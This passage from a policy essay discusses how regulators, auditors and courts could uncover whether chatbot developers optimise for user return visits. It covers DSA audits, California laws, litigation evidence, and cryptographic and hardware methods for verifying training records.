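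The Digital Services Act requires the risk assessment to cover serious harm to people's mental well-being, including how the design of a company's algorithms contributes to it. OpenAI could hardly assess the risk of emotional dependence properly without considering what it trains and selects ChatGPT to do. It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the service's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience, and that many conversations never involve a web search. They think the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, a lonely user's conversations with ChatGPT could fall outside the part of the law best suited to them.

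Regulators have a more direct route in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets them require a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. "Testing" could plausibly include A/B tests. According to Recital 96, an explanatory note in the law, requests may extend to training data and the algorithms themselves. Approved researchers who study systemic risks and have no commercial interest can also apply for data. A company that fears for its trade secrets has 15 days to object to a researcher's request. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator makes the final decision.

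Auditors have the widest access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) entitles them to the data, staff, computer systems and testing environments they need. They may see documents on how the company makes decisions, and the regulation suggests interviewing engineers and data scientists. It also discusses chat functions built on large language models. In principle, this is most of the access an audit of ChatGPT's objective would require, but the auditor has to use it to determine whether OpenAI complied with the Digital Services Act. The first audit period begins around the start of 2027 and the report is due within a year, so the public may not see it until 2028.

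### What auditors have done with this access

Social media companies published their first audits under these rules at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found that auditors avoided the hardest questions. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared the recommender system's documentation and code with Google's public description and concluded that the main parameters matched. This is a step in an audit of the objective, because it tests a company's statement against its code. But EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, so readers can't tell from the audit whether those parameters were good ones.

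EY also agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations, so its audit of Facebook used Meta's own definitions of ambiguous terms. EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment because the Commission was already investigating it, and KPMG gave none on TikTok's for the same reason. Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding these conclusions. FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessments despite a similar investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust ones. The rules therefore allow a more demanding audit than most companies received.

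*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't examine every change to its recommender system during the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its method for telling minors from adults but gave no accuracy figures, and YouTube received a positive conclusion. If this pattern is typical, an auditor candid about the limits of a test makes the client look worse. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain stronger evidence.

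Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, found that companies and auditors defined key terms inconsistently. *DSA Risk Assessment*, from Liberties and EPD, describes recommender systems as the part of the risk reports that outsiders are least able to assess, partly because the reports lack measurable outcomes.

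Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users and recording how the algorithm responds. This would work well for checking a rule against showing minors personalized advertisements, because an auditor can observe a violation. It would work less well for checking an objective, since several objectives could produce the same responses. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can collect the public posts that a feed promotes, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

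### Laws and cases on addictive design

BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok to change what the EU considers an addictive design or face heavy fines. In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalized recommender system. It suggested turning off infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. The first two remedies change features. Adapting the recommender could mean changing what it maximizes, but TikTok might also satisfy the Commission by keeping the same objective and limiting what the recommender can show.

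California regulates chatbots more specifically. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal users, remind known minors to take a break every three hours, and take measures against sexual content for minors. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. As introduced, the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. The provision would have restricted what a chatbot does, not which metric its developer uses to choose a release.

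Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, summarizes its rules for children:

- Push notifications are off by default.
- A session generally lasts no more than an hour, and the daily total is two hours.
- The chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations by default, with an exception for some older teenagers.
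- Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks.

From July 2027, an operator must also complete a child-safety risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Brinsa thinks even training a chatbot to be warmer might count as a substantial modification. The law can also cover general-purpose assistants that sustain a relationship with the user over many conversations.

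These rules cover features, outputs and risk assessments. Neither SB 243 nor anything in Brinsa's summary requires an operator to disclose a reward signal or a launch metric, so B's developer could comply and keep its target. The two-hour daily limit wouldn't much affect that target, because a child who comes back the next day counts as a return whether they chat for ten minutes or two hours. Turning off notifications would probably lower the return rate, but the developer could still release whichever version brought back the most children without them. The rule on emotional reliance is the main obstacle, since it restricts one of the easiest ways to get children to return. It also covers behavior that develops over many conversations.

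The case for stopping there is much the same as the case for regulating outcomes, since a rule against fostering dependence protects children whatever the developer's objective. But a regulator enforcing that rule would still want to know what a chatbot's developer rewards. Knowing this would help the regulator decide which chatbots to examine first and judge whether a violation was likely to return in the next version.

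### What lawsuits and leaks have revealed

Lawsuits have exposed internal targets that no published report contained. According to KGI, documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors. In October 2024, NPR published more details from a badly redacted filing by Kentucky's attorney general. When TikTok tested a tool with a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The documents indicated that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, not by whether teenagers spent less time there.

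An auditor would want that evidence, because a behavioral test of the app would have found a time limit that worked as described, and TikTok could truthfully have told regulators that it offered one. Only the internal documents revealed the limit's small effect and how TikTok measured its success. Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act have a similar gap. KGI notes that YouTube's assessment lists screen-time tools as a response to behavioral addiction but doesn't describe whether they reduce it.

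Leaks have provided even more exact evidence. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released documents about how the company ranked posts. The Washington Post reported, based on those documents, that in 2017 Facebook began weighting emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times as heavily as likes. This is one of the few times the public has learned both a major company's ranking weights and its employees' worries about them.

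Similar evidence about chatbots may follow. The subpoena that 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI in June 2026 covers records on user retention, so it could reveal launch metrics that no statute requires the company to publish. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model and lawmakers to get ideas from it about which problems to prohibit.

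Litigation has a major advantage over the technical methods described below, because emails and testimony can reveal why a company chose a metric. But plaintiffs usually sue after someone has been harmed, and they quote the documents that help their case. A damaging email may reflect only one employee's view and have had no effect on any release. Courts may seal other documents, and a settlement can end a case before much becomes public. By September 2026, Meta had reached a large settlement with state attorneys general over alleged harms to minors.

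### Access by invitation

Some developers now voluntarily give outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

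OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and can publish its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delay matters more for a chatbot than for most products, because the version described in a report may be out of date a few weeks later.

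Some of this work probably covers reward signals. Apollo's study of OpenAI's training, for example, would be hard to do without learning what the training rewards. But neither company is publicly known to have asked its assessors to examine launch metrics, such as return rates and growth targets, or the candidates it rejected. The assessors mostly study catastrophic risks, so evidence that an assistant makes people lonelier might not concern them even if they came across it.

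Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, gives three examples from social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Assessors who want continued access therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. But METR and the others can already examine evidence that a regulator might need years to obtain, and their work could show legislators which kinds of access are practical.

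### Checking a disclosed training objective

Suppose B's developer gives an auditor training code that sets the weight on return visits to zero. The auditor still has to determine whether that code produced the released model.

An easy precaution is to make the records hard to rewrite undetected. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The developer could compute fingerprints of its code, data, reward models and saved versions of the model during training, sign them, and immediately send them to a third party. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the files. If the developer later hands over the files, the auditor can confirm that they haven't changed. This works for models of any size, but a developer who originally logged false information would still pass the check.

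To detect false entries, the auditor can repeat part of the training. The developer divides the run into segments and saves the model after each one. The auditor picks some segments at random, starts from the saved version, applies the stated code and data, and compares the result with the next saved version. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the developer secretly rewarded return visits in k of them. If the auditor repeats n segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about

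1 − (1 − n/1,000)ᵏ

If the developer used the hidden reward in 50 of the run's 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeats 58 segments has a 95% chance of detecting it. For a run that cost $10 million, repeating them would cost about $580,000. If the developer concentrates the hidden reward in five segments, the auditor has to repeat about 450, nearly half the run, for the same chance of detection. Storage is a smaller problem. A model with eight billion parameters takes up roughly 100 gigabytes when saved with the information needed to resume training, so 1,000 saved versions would fill about 100 terabytes.

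Repeating a training run rarely gives identical results, because different processors round numbers differently and the small errors grow. An auditor who tolerates small mismatches gives a dishonest developer room to hide small changes. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this for small models by recording how certain numbers were rounded. They reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter language model exactly on three types of processor. With reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to save the model's responses during training or the random seeds used to generate them. The auditor can also run the stated reward code on a sample of these responses and compare the scores with the log, which takes much less computation than retraining.

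The training data need a separate check, since a developer could leave out a file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol based on the fact that models fit examples they have just seen slightly better than other examples. If a saved version of the model does not fit the data it was supposedly just trained on better than other data, something is wrong with the record. In tests on small language models, the protocol caught many kinds of false record. For B, it could reveal that the developer had added or removed conversations, but not how the developer had scored them.

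A developer that refuses to reveal its data or weights could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its inputs. The developer could prove, for example, that it trained the released model with a reward formula that gives return visits no weight, while keeping the model and the data secret. The obstacle is computing time. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving each training step took 15 minutes, although anyone could check the finished proof in a fraction of a second. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, one step for a model with eight billion parameters would take over eight days, and a run of 912 steps about 21 years. To be practical at that size,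 the proof would need far faster methods, far more processors, or both.

Proving individual scores is far more practical. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter language model had produced a given output. At that rate, a developer could prove 1,000 randomly chosen scores from a reward model of that size in about ten days on one machine. The auditor would learn that the scores in the log came from the reward model whose fingerprint the developer had registered, without seeing the model. But the auditor would still need to query that model to learn what it favors.

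Secure hardware can cover a whole run with the least overhead. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the program. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this protection slows Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. For typical requests to a language model, the slowdown was usually less than 7%, and there was almost none for the largest model they tested. They didn't measure training across thousands of processors, where protecting the data that passes between machines could slow the work more. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors after getting physical access to the machines, and a developer with its own data center always has that access.

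### Business decisions

All these methods confirm that somebody ran a particular computation, but they don't cover business decisions. If B's developer used return visits only to choose among finished candidates in a meeting, every log would still be genuine, every repeated segment would match, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the reward formula gave return visits no weight.

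The methods also can't prove that the records are complete. A signed log shows that a training run took place, but not that there were no others. If the company tested ten candidates and registered only four, the auditor would need other evidence to discover the other six, such as computing bills or records from the system that assigns users to A/B tests.

Advance registration could narrow the gap. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the results, so that they can't switch to a more flattering one. A developer could register each candidate's fingerprint before an A/B test, along with a launch rule such as "release the candidate with the best four-week usefulness reports, provided it passes the safety suite". The auditor could then apply the rule to the results and see whether it selects the version the company released. The company could depart from its rule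 but would have to explain why. Registration wouldn't stop a company from trying candidates informally beforehand, and it wouldn't reveal why the company preferred one rule to another. For that, an auditor would still need documents, interviews and perhaps a whistleblower.

### Trade secrets, cost and independence

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping reward weights secret. Good ones are expensive to find, and competitors could copy them. Publishing them could also help people manipulate the system, as when writers tailor their posts to a feed's known weights. These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against showing the evidence to an auditor bound to secrecy. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already allows companies to leave confidential parts out of published audit reports, provided that secrecy does not adversely affect the audit itself.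 An auditor's employees may later work for a competitor, but having them read the most sensitive files on the company's own computers would reduce that risk.

An audit that takes one person 30 to 65 weeks would cost $150,000 to $325,000, assuming $5,000 a week. A company with a billion users could easily afford that, but it could ruin a startup. Requiring audits only above a threshold, such as the 45 million users in the Digital Services Act, would spare small developers, although a companion app with a few hundred thousand very lonely users might do more harm per person than ChatGPT does.

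Regulators may find the work harder to staff than companies do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. If they all worked on nothing else for 46 weeks a year, they could complete about 25 to 55 such audits. That is enough for roughly one audit a year of each of the 30 or so providers that received the first requests, but ChatGPT's main model has at times had a major update every ten weeks. The unit will have to rely on outside auditors or examine only a few companies closely.

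Outside auditors depend on their clients for money. The Digital Services Act makes companies choose and pay their own auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, it bars auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit, and auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. But an auditor who is too strict can still lose next year's contract. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round, so it had a lot of business to lose. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating auditors and publicly funded ones as neglected alternatives. Letting the regulator choose the auditor and bill the company would remove the most direct pressure. It wouldn't increase the number of people who understand reward models, many of whom currently work for developers or hope to.

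The first audits also support the objection that a legal duty to audit objectives would produce more paperwork than insight. An auditor could confirm that a company has an objective, that a committee approved it, and that the documentation form is filled in to the expected length. Stricter templates could help, but they can also become a checklist, and Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards would not suit every platform. Belli's comparison with food law suggests a better approach. A food company has to document its procedures, but the law also defines what "safe" means, and inspectors take their own samples.

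A regulator could require chatbot companies to provide more than a description of their procedures. It could ask for the test scores of every candidate in the last five launches, the results of the auditor's own matched-pair tests of the reward models, and an explanation for each launch in which the company chose more return visits over more useful answers. Companies would soon learn to prepare for these requests too, but B's developer would find it hard to do so without comparing its return rate with some measure of whether users were better off. No law currently requires that comparison.
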